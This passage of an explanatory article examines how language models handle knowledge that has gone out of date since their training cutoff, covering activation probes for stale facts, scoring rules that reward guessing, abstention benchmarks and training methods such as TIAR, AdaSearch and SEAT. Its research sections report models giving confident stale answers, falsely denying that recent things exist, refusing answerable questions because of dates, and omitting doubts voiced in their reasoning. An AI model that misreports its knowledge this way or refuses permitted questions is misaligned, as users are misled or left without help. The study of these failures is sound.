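Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples are too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. However, one new rule is relevant to Gemini 3's errors. OpenAI wants its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if a task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule is about actions, but similar caution about dates would have stopped Gemini from treating a real newsletter as fiction.

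### Three policies for one frightened user

In a hypothetical case, a parent tells an assistant in December 2026 that a neighbour has heard the tap water is unsafe. The parent has just used it to make up a baby's bottle and asks whether the claim is true. The assistant's knowledge ends in June. A developer could have instructed it to search first, to answer with a warning, or to decline to confirm or deny the claim.

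Searching first is the only policy that can settle the question. If the water company posted a notice an hour ago, the assistant can give the affected streets and say whether boiling the water makes it safe. Boiling kills germs but doesn't remove chemicals such as nitrates, and nothing the model learned before June can show which problem this is. But the assistant needs to know where the parent lives, and it may find an old notice or one for another town, or the company may not have posted one yet. The parent also gets no advice until the search finishes, and many businesses deploy assistants that cannot search.

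An assistant that answers with a warning can help immediately in any product. The best answers include advice that doesn't depend on the date, such as using ready-made formula until the parent has spoken to the water company. In the worst case, the assistant replies, "I'm not aware of any problem with your water, but my information may be out of date." That reply follows Anthropic's rule for current events almost exactly, but a frightened parent who wants good news may take it to mean the water is safe.

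An assistant that declines to confirm or deny a warning avoids endorsing a hoax or talking the parent out of heeding a real one. But a parent who hears only "I can't confirm or deny that" still doesn't know what to do with the bottle. In Claude's apps, the next step is to suggest web search, which may mean asking the parent to change a setting. If a clinic copied this rule into a chatbot without search, the chatbot would suggest a feature it doesn't have.

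The parent needs the same reply however they word the question, but under Anthropic's prompt the wording can determine which of the last two policies Claude follows. "Is there a warning about the water?" is a request for current information, so Claude should give the latest it has, with a caveat. If the parent instead writes "My neighbour says there's a warning", Claude should treat it as a claim and neither confirm nor deny it.

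The policies work best when applied to separate parts of the reply. The assistant should first give the precaution, which is safe whether or not the warning is real. It should then search for the notice if it can, and neither confirm nor deny the warning until it finds it. Without search, it could reply: "Don't give your baby any more of that water for now. Use ready-made formula if you have it. I can't tell whether the warning is real, because my information ends in June and I can't search. Your water company can tell you if you call the number on your bill. If your baby has drunk some or seems unwell, call a doctor or nurse line now."

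A developer could write this as a general rule in the same form as Anthropic's rule on children's medicines. When a user asks about a possible danger, the assistant would give the easiest safe precaution and look for a notice from the responsible authority. If it found none, it would offer no reassurance from memory and would tell the user whom to ask. The rule would cover floods, product recalls and frauds that were unknown when the developer wrote it.

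## A signal inside models that a fact has gone out of date

Anthropic's instructions leave Claude to judge which of its facts have probably changed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports a related signal in the internal activity of six small open models. The signal predicts whether a fact has changed since the model's cutoff, even when the model gives the old answer with high confidence. The models do not seem to use this signal when they answer.

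### Why a stale answer can be as confident as a true one

A language model writes by giving each possible next word fragment a probability. A common measure of its uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each fragment and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives one name 95 per cent and another 5 per cent, the entropy is 0.20. If it gives five names 20 per cent each, the entropy is 1.61, and a developer could have the assistant run a search.

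These probabilities come from the training text. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who had left office in January 2023, about four months after the model's cutoff. The training text included years of pages naming Wolf as governor. His departure didn't change those pages or the model's weights, so the model assigns his name as high a probability now as it did when he was governor.

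The researchers also measured confidence in even older answers, which named someone who had left the post before the training cutoff. One such answer named Thomas Tuchel as coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. An entropy threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55 per cent of these answers, and 31 per cent had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected if confidence were the same for stale and correct answers. Confidence therefore tends to be somewhat lower for stale answers, but the overlap is too large to separate them from correct ones this way.

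Asking the same question several times does not solve the problem. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups. This predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. The method should catch an invented helpline number, which would probably differ between attempts. But if a model names Wolf all ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that the method is not suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

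Some errors also resemble correct recall inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of wrong answer. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together, or it may give an arbitrary city for someone it has learned little about. To tell them apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the answer's probabilities shifted.

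In a Llama model, existing detectors reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the arbitrary errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors based on strong associations. These association-based errors made up 14 per cent of answers about famous subjects and 1 per cent of answers about the most obscure. Cheang and colleagues did not test outdated facts, but a former governor's name has the same kind of strong association with the state.

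Confidence is a weak guide in larger models too. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* tested 11 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 between a model's uncertainty and whether a question's answer can change. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation.

### Training a probe on changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues took their questions from Wikidata, a public database that records when people took up and left their posts. The 3,511 questions cover 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners. Each asks about a year between 2010 and 2026 when the same person or company held the role all year. The six models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

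Whether a fact counts as changed depends on the model's cutoff. If a team replaced its coach in December 2023, that fact counts as changed for Llama 2, which has a 2022 cutoff, but not for Qwen 2.5, which has a 2024 cutoff. A fact can count as changed even if the model never learned the old one, in this case the earlier coach's name.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these at the start of the model's answer and trained a linear probe on them, which computes

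score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h values are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the fact has changed. The researchers trained the probe on 80 per cent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about a fact in the same group, so the probe could not succeed by memorising labels.

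The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models and averaged 0.87. An AUROC of 0.87 means the probe would score a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one 87 per cent of the time. Eleven measures based on confidence, consistency or truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance.

The activations also contain information that hardly affects the answer. A second probe distinguished wrong answers that named a former office-holder from those that matched nobody on record, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Yet when the researchers traced how much each layer contributed to the chosen word, the patterns for the two kinds of error were nearly the same. Some of the samples were small. Qwen 2.5, for example, gave only 18 wrong answers that named a former office-holder.

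### Testing simpler explanations

The probe might have relied on the year in the question, because questions about changed facts mostly concerned years after the cutoff. When the researchers included all years, the AUROC rose to between 0.94 and 0.98, so the main results use only questions about years after each model's cutoff. The year could still be a clue in these questions, since facts have more time to change by a later year. But when the researchers removed date words from the questions, the average AUROC for five models fell only from 0.92 to 0.88.

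The probe does not seem to respond to every outdated name. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 answered Toshiba, though the correct answer was Sharp. That answer was out of date, but the owner had changed before the model's cutoff, so the fact counted as unchanged. Answers like this one scored an average of −5.7 on Llama 2, while answers like the one about Tuchel averaged +4.1. The first average was negative and the second positive on all six models.

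The researchers trained separate probes for correctness and uncertainty to check whether the drift signal was just a form of confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the drift probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the other two. On its own, this is weak evidence that the drift signal is distinct, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

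Removing those directions is a stronger test. For a single direction w of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

which subtracts the part of the activations that lies along w. In two dimensions, removing the direction (1, 0) from the point (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Elbadry and colleagues removed the correctness and uncertainty directions together, then trained a new drift probe on what remained. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. When they removed ten correctness or ten uncertainty directions, it changed by at most 0.006. A more complex, non-linear measure of confidence might still overlap with the signal.

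The researchers also asked pairs of models with different training cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score at least 97.5 per cent of the time, even when the cutoffs were only three months apart.

The tests on unseen facts are better evidence than the comparisons between models on identical questions. The shared questions don't rule out explanations based on wording, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels set by that model's cutoff, and two probes could have learned to score the same wording differently. One of these comparisons also used 985 questions, more than the roughly 700 in a fifth of the dataset, so it may have included facts from the probes' training.

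### Predicting staleness from the rate of change

A model trained in 2023 can't have learned who took office in 2025. The probe must therefore be predicting changes from what the model learned earlier. The simplest prediction of this kind needs no access to the model at all. It uses only how often the fact changed before the cutoff:

s = 1 − exp(−ρΔt)

Here ρ is the average number of changes per year and Δt is the number of years since the cutoff. The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at every moment. The chance of no change is then exp(−ρΔt), so s is the chance of at least one change. The earlier estimates for a program with three security updates a year use the same assumption.

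The table applies it to a fact that changes twice a year, such as the newest version of a program, and to one that changes once a decade, such as the owner of a long-established company.

| Time since the cutoff | Changes twice a year (ρ = 2) | Changes once a decade (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 5% |
| 1 year | 86% | 10% |
| 2 years | 98% | 18% |
| 5 years | Over 99.9% | 39% |

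The first fact is more likely than not to be out of date after about four months, and the second after about seven years.

The formula's AUROC was 0.71 on the 92 per cent of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff. This was higher than any confidence measure's score but lower than the probe's 0.91 on the same questions. The probe's advantage may come from things a model can learn before its cutoff, such as a scheduled election or an announced retirement.

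Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, had used a related idea on models trained with answers from 2018. By 2021, 48 per cent of the answers in their test had changed. One model's accuracy fell from 36 to 17 per cent, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.26. Zhang and Choi trained a separate program to predict how long a fact would last, and lowered the model's confidence if more time than that had passed. This cut the gap by 50 to 60 per cent. The model still did not have the new answers, but its confidence became a better guide to which of its answers to check.

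For a fact with no recorded changes, ρ is zero, so the formula gives a zero probability that the fact is stale, however old it is. Such facts made up 8 per cent of the questions, and on these the formula could do no better than chance, while the probe reached 0.78. The formula would also treat the statement "there are no known attacks on this flaw" as permanently true. A developer would do better to use the rate at which attackers begin exploiting similar flaws.

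A developer who lacks a fact's history can also predict from the question whether its answer will change. Using only the question's wording, the classifier in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, ahead of all 12 language models tested on the same task. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. The classifier does not estimate how soon an answer will change, so it would treat a browser version and the ownership of an old company alike.

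### Checking the most suspect fifth of answers

Elbadry and colleagues also tested how well each method chooses which answers to look up. They ranked the test questions by each method's score, replaced the model's answers to the top 20 per cent with the correct ones from Wikidata, and kept its answers to the rest.

| How the assistant chooses what to check | Stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
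| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first word fragment | 45% |
| Rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

In a batch with 100 stale answers, the probe would therefore catch 63 and miss 37. The effect on overall accuracy was smaller, because many of the errors were unrelated to staleness. Accuracy was 76.5 per cent with the probe, 73.0 per cent with entropy and 71.7 per cent with random checks. Matching the probe with entropy required checking 29 per cent of the questions. These figures assume that every lookup returns the right answer, but live searches often do not.

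Entropy's 45 per cent is surprisingly high for a measure that was close to chance on the earlier test. It may have ranked guesses about changed facts near the top and confident stale answers near the bottom, which would catch many errors early and then very few. A second test, which excluded answers that matched nobody on record, supports this explanation. In that test, the probe caught 66 per cent of the stale errors on average, while the best confidence-based method caught 34 per cent.

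The rate-of-change formula may be the more useful result for companies that build on someone else's model. Commercial developers seldom give customers access to activations, so a bank whose chatbot runs on a closed model could not train a probe. But it could record how often its own fees and phone numbers change, and have the chatbot look up the ones most likely to be out of date.

### Detecting ignorance or reacting to dates

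A model might decline a question because it lacks the answer, or because the question contains a recent date. Kazei built a test called ConfabQA to help separate these two causes (*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, 2026). Some of its 784 questions concern events after the models' training cutoffs. Others concern older facts that are either well known or so obscure that a small model will probably get them wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B, Alibaba's 1.7-billion-parameter model.

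| Kind of question | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen got two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong but declined none of them, whereas a model that could detect its own ignorance should have declined some. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which named a year. A simple text classifier could use the year and other wording to tell, with about 95 per cent accuracy, whether a question fell before or after the cutoff. Qwen's refusals therefore look largely like a reaction to dates, much as some commercial assistants searched more often when a question contained time-related wording.

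Some of the answers that the test counted as refusals were false denials. For example, when asked who starred in the 2025 film *Mickey 17*, the model replied that no such film existed as of its knowledge cutoff in 2023. An AI system with web access, used as a second check, reclassified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. A recent date can evidently lead a model either to admit that it does not know or to deny that something exists.

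The model declined some questions about recent events and answered others wrongly. Nearly all of these questions named a year, so dates do not fully explain the difference. The best text classifier predicted whether the model would decline or answer wrongly with 77 per cent accuracy. A probe that read the model's activations before it wrote anything reached 87 per cent. The activations therefore contain information about the coming refusal that the classifier did not extract from the wording.

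That information may be more about how the answer will begin than whether the model has the fact. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed its activations in the direction associated with refusal. When the push was about as large as the activations, 97 per cent of the answers opened like a refusal, but only 30 per cent ended as one. In one case the model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*. Simply forcing the first word to be "As" produced refusals 37 per cent of the time. A phrase about the cutoff is therefore not evidence that the rest of the sentence is reliable.

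Meta's Llama 3.2 3B behaved differently, declining 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. It also declined 63 per cent of a sample from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, while Qwen declined under 2 per cent. PopQA does not focus on recent events, so unfamiliar names are a more likely cause of Llama's refusals than dates. Models therefore seem to differ in whether they react to their own ignorance, and Kazei suspects that post-training is the cause.

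An automated check of 400 ConfabQA questions about recent events flagged 22 for a wrong reference answer or a false premise. According to the dataset's own dates, 107 of the "after the cutoff" questions concern something from before the stated cutoff. These errors make the accuracy figures less certain, but they can't explain why Qwen declined none of the 296 older questions.

Kazei compares every probe with a classifier that reads only the question, and the drift probe needs the same comparison. Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a fact's history of change, but not with a text classifier trained on the same labels. The question's wording could help predict whether a fact is out of date, because football clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners. The probe did more than recognise the kind of fact, since it reached 0.81 to 0.93 within each of the four kinds. It may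 still have relied partly on general knowledge about which clubs or countries change leaders often. An assistant could use that knowledge to decide what to check, but a probe that relied on it would not show that the model can detect which of its own memories are old.

### How far the signal reaches

All six models in the drift study are far smaller than the models behind the main commercial assistants, and Elbadry and colleagues have not yet tested larger ones. The facts tested are also unusually tidy, with one holder at a time and recorded dates. When they extended the dataset to 18 kinds of fact and tested the probe on a kind it had not been trained on, the average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82. That is encouraging for other subjects, but every answer was still a person, an organisation or a title, and they leave software versions, laws and medical guidelines to future work.

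The signal is weakest for facts that seldom appear alongside a date. The AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a large public collection of web text, and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. Details of a little-used program probably belong in the second group. Training a probe also requires examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and few of these exist when a model is new.

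Neither the probe nor the formula applies to a new threat such as the meter letter, because no earlier fact has changed. Llama's refusals on PopQA suggest that unfamiliar names can lead a model to decline to answer. But the letter carries a familiar company's name, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that errors about familiar names are the hardest to detect.

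## Training models to abstain or search when their knowledge is stale

Developers might be able to train models to act on signals like the one the drift probe detected by rewarding them for abstaining or searching when they should. But most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong guess on such a test scores the same as "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to keep the one that guesses.

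OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined 1 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but made nearly three times as many errors. The table shows how each would score on 100 questions with points deducted for errors.

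| Penalty for an error | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

A penalty of about 0.04 points is enough to put the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 1 or more, a model that never answered would beat both.

Kalai and colleagues derive the penalty from the confidence a developer wants. Suppose a model should answer only when it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

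p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70 per cent sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 50 per cent needs a penalty of 1, and 90 per cent needs 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75 per cent as 2, which would put the threshold at 67 per cent.)

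Wrong answers about threats need much larger penalties. The one-in-400 limit for reassuring someone about the meter letter corresponds to a confidence threshold of 99.75 per cent and a penalty of 399 points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with scoring that penalises wrong answers. They stated the scoring rule in each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions so that a model could adjust its caution to the penalty. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, Gemini's from 71 to 61 per cent. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's average score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models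 scored below zero without the safeguard.

Like semantic entropy, the safeguard would do little about stale answers, because a model tends to repeat them. The researchers also concede that users rarely say how costly an error would be, so an assistant would have to infer the stakes from the subject of the question.

Their theory also suggests that models are prone to errors about new threats that appear only once in their training data, such as a fraud that one local paper reported just before the cutoff. For example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every page is accurate.

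### AbstentionBench and its stale questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the standard test of abstention, evaluates 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. The datasets fall into six categories: questions with no known answer, false premises, matters of opinion, missing context, unclear intent and stale information. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human markers on 88 per cent of a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

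The stale questions come from FreshQA, a question set that its maintainers keep up to date. The researchers compared the editions of 28 October and 18 December 2024, chosen because the latest training cutoff among their models falls between them. The model should abstain from questions whose answers changed between the two editions and answer the rest.

This rule depends on hindsight. Suppose ten football clubs each have a one in ten chance of replacing their coach in a given period, and one does. To get full marks, the model must abstain on that club and answer on the other nine. But it may have learned nothing before its cutoff that sets that club apart, so even an ideal model would lose marks.

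Under its instructions, the judge counts an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the cutoff as an abstention, so a model can pass the stale questions by adding the same warning to every answer. The instructions also include the label for whether abstention was correct, which could bias the judge's verdict.

The main finding was that training for reasoning made abstention worse. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. Two such models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models reason for longer, it solved more problems but got no better at abstaining, and on one dataset got worse. The chains of thought often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Size didn't help either, since Llama models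 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a later study that tested whether models refuse impossible or ambiguous instructions for a robot, also found that higher reasoning effort lowered abstention across OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family. Model size again made little difference.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report stale-question scores for three more recent commercial models and a small Llama model they trained to abstain. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of 56 changed and 44 unchanged answers, so the reader can calculate how often each model abstained unnecessarily.

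| Model | Abstained when the answer had changed | Abstained when it had not | Correct when it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 27% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 20% | 0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 71% | 48% | 52% |

Gemini 3 seems to do worst on the changed answers. But those answers changed in late 2024, and Google gives the Gemini 3 family a cutoff of January 2025, so the model may have learned the new ones. The test counts giving a current answer as a failure to abstain, even though a model that knows the answer should give it. Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score to overconfidence, but newer knowledge could explain part of that too. For the same reason, some of Claude's abstentions may have been unnecessary. The stale questions in AbstentionBench are now outdated, and a fair test of a current model would need answers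 that changed after June 2026.

### Teaching refusals by example

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to find questions it gets wrong and train it to decline them. Researchers ask the model each question many times and compare its answers with a key. If none is right, they make "I don't know" the correct response and train the model further on the relabelled questions. Meta used a similar method for Llama 3.

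Pan and colleagues compared training by rewards with R-Tuning, a form of training on refusals, which they ran with 256 attempts at each question. On the stale questions, a Llama model trained on refusals abstained on 66 per cent of those whose answers had changed and got 40 per cent of the others right. The same model trained by rewards abstained on 76 per cent of the changed questions and got 54 per cent of the unchanged ones right. The two methods were nearly equal for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so the benefit of training by rewards depends on the model.

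Refusal training with an answer key as old as the model can teach it to recognise ignorance but not outdated knowledge. If the key dates from 2022, when Tom Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania, all 256 of Llama 2's attempts to name the governor may count as correct, so the training doesn't change the stale answer. If the key dates from 2024, all 256 are wrong, and the model learns to decline.

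Very little training can make a model much more willing to abstain. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on one arithmetic problem, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. They told a frozen copy of the model to abstain if a question was unanswerable, then used ten small updates to train the model, without that instruction, to match the copy's word probabilities. The share of unanswerable problems the trained model handled correctly rose from 48 to 86 per cent, on subjects ranging from mathematics to history. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 92 to 89 per cent, and it wrongly abstained on 2.6 per cent of them, up from none.

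When Li and Gu restored the missing rate to the problem and repeated the training on a smaller model, the gain on unanswerable problems disappeared, so the missing fact was essential. The study suggests that the models could already detect such gaps but had learned to answer anyway.

Outdated facts may be harder to handle, because nothing is missing from the question "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" and a model's chain of thought may contain no doubt to train on. The drift signal might work instead, but Li and Gu did not test outdated facts.

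### Rewards for abstaining and for calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries each question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A simple scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule with t = 0.5, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Pan and colleagues mention a variant in which abstaining earns 2t − 1 and a user can choose the threshold t. At t = 0.9, abstaining earns 0.8, so answering is better only if the model is more than 90 per cent sure.

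Their own method, TIAR, estimates how hard each question is from the attempts themselves. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which one is right, five are wrong and two abstain. The average reward is −0.5, so abstaining, with a reward of 0, is better than average and training already encourages it. Of the six real attempts, only one in six was right, so TIAR adds a further bonus:

bonus = 1 − 2 × (share of real attempts that were right) = 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67

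If five of the six had been right, the bonus would have been −0.67, discouraging abstention. On the stale questions, the bonus brought no clear gain over the fixed rewards. The Llama model's combined score for abstaining when, and only when, it should was 74.5 out of 100 with the bonus and 74.7 without it.

Both schemes have a weakness when the model is confident in a stale answer. If all eight attempts name Tom Wolf and the answer key is up to date, every attempt earns −1. No attempt scores above the average, so training has nothing to reinforce. The bonus for abstaining doesn't help, because no attempt abstains. A developer would first have to get the model to abstain occasionally, for example by training it on some refusal examples.

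Another approach rewards the model for stating an accurate probability. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, describe an earlier system, SaySelf, that first learned from reflections written by GPT-4 and then used reinforcement learning to calibrate the confidence it stated. One suitable penalty is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts:

penalty = (c − y)²

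where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right on 30 per cent of questions about current threats. If it always states 95 per cent confidence, its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.7 × 0.95², or about 0.63. If it states 30 per cent, the penalty falls to 0.21, the lowest it can reach with one fixed figure. To improve further, it has to work out which answers are more likely to be right.

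This suits stale facts better than a choice between answering and abstaining. In the football coaches example, a model that gave each name 90 per cent confidence would be well calibrated, even though it could not identify which coach had left.

### AdaSearch and the choice between memory and search

Lin and colleagues train small Qwen and Llama models in two stages, first to answer questions and then to decide whether to search. In the first stage, the model answers each question both from memory and with a search tool, and earns a reward for every correct answer. The researchers then ask the trained model each question several more times without search. If it is right often enough, they label the question as needing no search.

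In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it knows the answer and earns a reward if its decision matches the label. In use, it makes this decision before answering from memory or searching. Because the model writes out its reasons, a developer can see why it skipped a search.

The researchers score the decisions with

F1 = 2S / (2S + W + N)

where S is the number of questions the model rightly answered without searching, W the number it should have searched for but did not, and N the number of needless searches. AdaSearch scored highest of the methods they compared, and lost only a little accuracy compared with a model that always searched.

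The formula does not count necessary searches. Search-R1, a model that always searched, answered 39.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 27.6 per cent for a similar model that could not search, but its F1 score was zero because it never skipped a search. The formula also penalises missed and needless searches equally. A missed search about a threat can do the user far more harm, so a developer working on threats would need to weight W far more heavily than N.

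AdaSearch also trained its models with a fixed search source, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia older than the models themselves. If the answer key is equally old, an outdated answer that matches it gets the label "no search needed", and training rewards the model for trusting that answer. The two-stage method could still work for stale facts, but the developer would have to label the questions using current answers and let the model search current pages.

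### SEAT and the side effects of adding new facts

A developer could instead reduce staleness by training an existing model on new facts. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAT* that this can stop the model from abstaining. They trained two small models, which had reliably declined questions they couldn't answer, on questions and answers about news from January to June 2025. With ordinary training, both models learned the news perfectly but stopped abstaining altogether on a separate set of unanswerable questions.

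In one example, the researchers asked a Llama model whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025. The correct answer was Pope Francis. The original model replied that it had no information. After ordinary training on unrelated, invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and a version trained with a lighter method answered Ringo Starr. The retrained models seem to have learned that every question has a short, definite answer.

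SEAT has two parts. It freezes most of the model's weights at random and adjusts only the rest, which limits how much the training can disturb. It also copies each training example with the main name replaced by an invented one, and penalises the model if its response to the copy differs from the original model's. The total penalty that training tries to reduce is

L = L(new facts) + γ × L(difference from the original model on the copies)

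where γ sets how much the second part matters. If a model learns that a certain company moved to Leeds, the altered copy discourages it from saying the same of a company it has never encountered.

People judged that SEAT's Llama model, after training on the news, still abstained properly on 98 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and its Qwen model on all of them. Mixing examples of unknown questions into ordinary training gave 65 per cent for Llama and 78 per cent for Qwen. R-Tuning gave 0 and 7 per cent, so a model may lose the refusals it learned earlier when it is next updated.

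For threats, the altered copies could also suppress useful suspicion of similar frauds. A fraud that imitates one electricity supplier will often imitate another a week later, and a model that has learned about the first should be suspicious of the second. SEAT would push the model back towards its earlier answers. A developer could avoid this by changing only details such as the supplier's name, the amount and the web address, and leaving the features common to all such frauds the same in both versions.

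### Why staleness is harder to teach than ignorance

A developer can find out what a model doesn't know by asking it questions, but can't know in advance which facts will go stale. When a model finishes training in June, the developer has no examples of facts that will change in August, although these are the ones users will ask about. By December the examples exist, but the developer may already be training the next model on text that includes them.

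One way to teach a model when to abstain or search is to train it on text up to the end of 2025, then use questions about facts that changed in the first half of 2026 as practice. This leaves the assistant without six months of knowledge, unless the developer then trains the same habit into a newer model. The practice examples should not reveal the new answers, because the model could memorise them without becoming more cautious about other facts.

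A model can learn to abstain based on the dates in questions instead of on whether its knowledge is stale. If every training question that calls for abstention mentions 2026 and every one that calls for an answer mentions 2015, the rule "decline anything about 2026" will score perfectly. Qwen's refusals on ConfabQA looked much like this. Such a rule fails to flag stale knowledge when a question has no date, and it makes a newer model decline questions about 2026 that it can answer.

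If most training questions call for a warning, a model can also score well by adding one to every reply. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows that a model may abstain often without being much better at detecting when it should. The study gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0 per cent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 per cent for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models.

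### A set of matched questions

A training and test set can rule out these shortcuts by pairing questions that look alike but need different replies. The table outlines such a set for a model that has a June 2026 cutoff and is used in December.

| Question about | Good reply without search | Good reply with search |
|---|---|---|
| A scam reported many times before June | Identify it and explain how it works | The same, plus any recent changes |
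| A similar scam first reported in August | Admit having no information and give a safe precaution | Cite the warning and its date |
| A similar scam that the developer has invented | The same as for the August scam | Say that the search found no reports, and keep the precaution |
| A program updated in August | Give the old version with a warning, or refer the user to the update menu | Give the new version |
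| A similar program not updated since March | The same as for the updated program | Confirm that the old version is current |
| A settled fact, such as a boiling point | Answer plainly | Answer plainly without searching |

The invented scam guards against both made-up descriptions and false denials. Without search, a model has no information about either the August scam or the invented one, so it should treat them alike. It fails if it describes the invented scam or says that either scam doesn't exist. The developer should check that no real fraud resembles the invented one too closely, and should keep its name off the web.

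The example of the two programs shows how to correct the hindsight problem in AbstentionBench. A model can't know that one program had an update in August and the other did not, so the scoring should not require it to treat them differently. The scoring should check whether the model's confidence across many such programs matches the share for which its knowledge is still current.

The developer should remove years and words such as "latest" from the questions so that the model doesn't rely on them. A simple text classifier can then try to guess from the wording alone whether each scam appeared before or after the cutoff. If it does much better than chance, the wording still reveals the answer. The developer shouldn't run this check when comparing questions about programs with questions about boiling points, because the model should use the wording there to recognize which kinds of fact change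 and may be stale.

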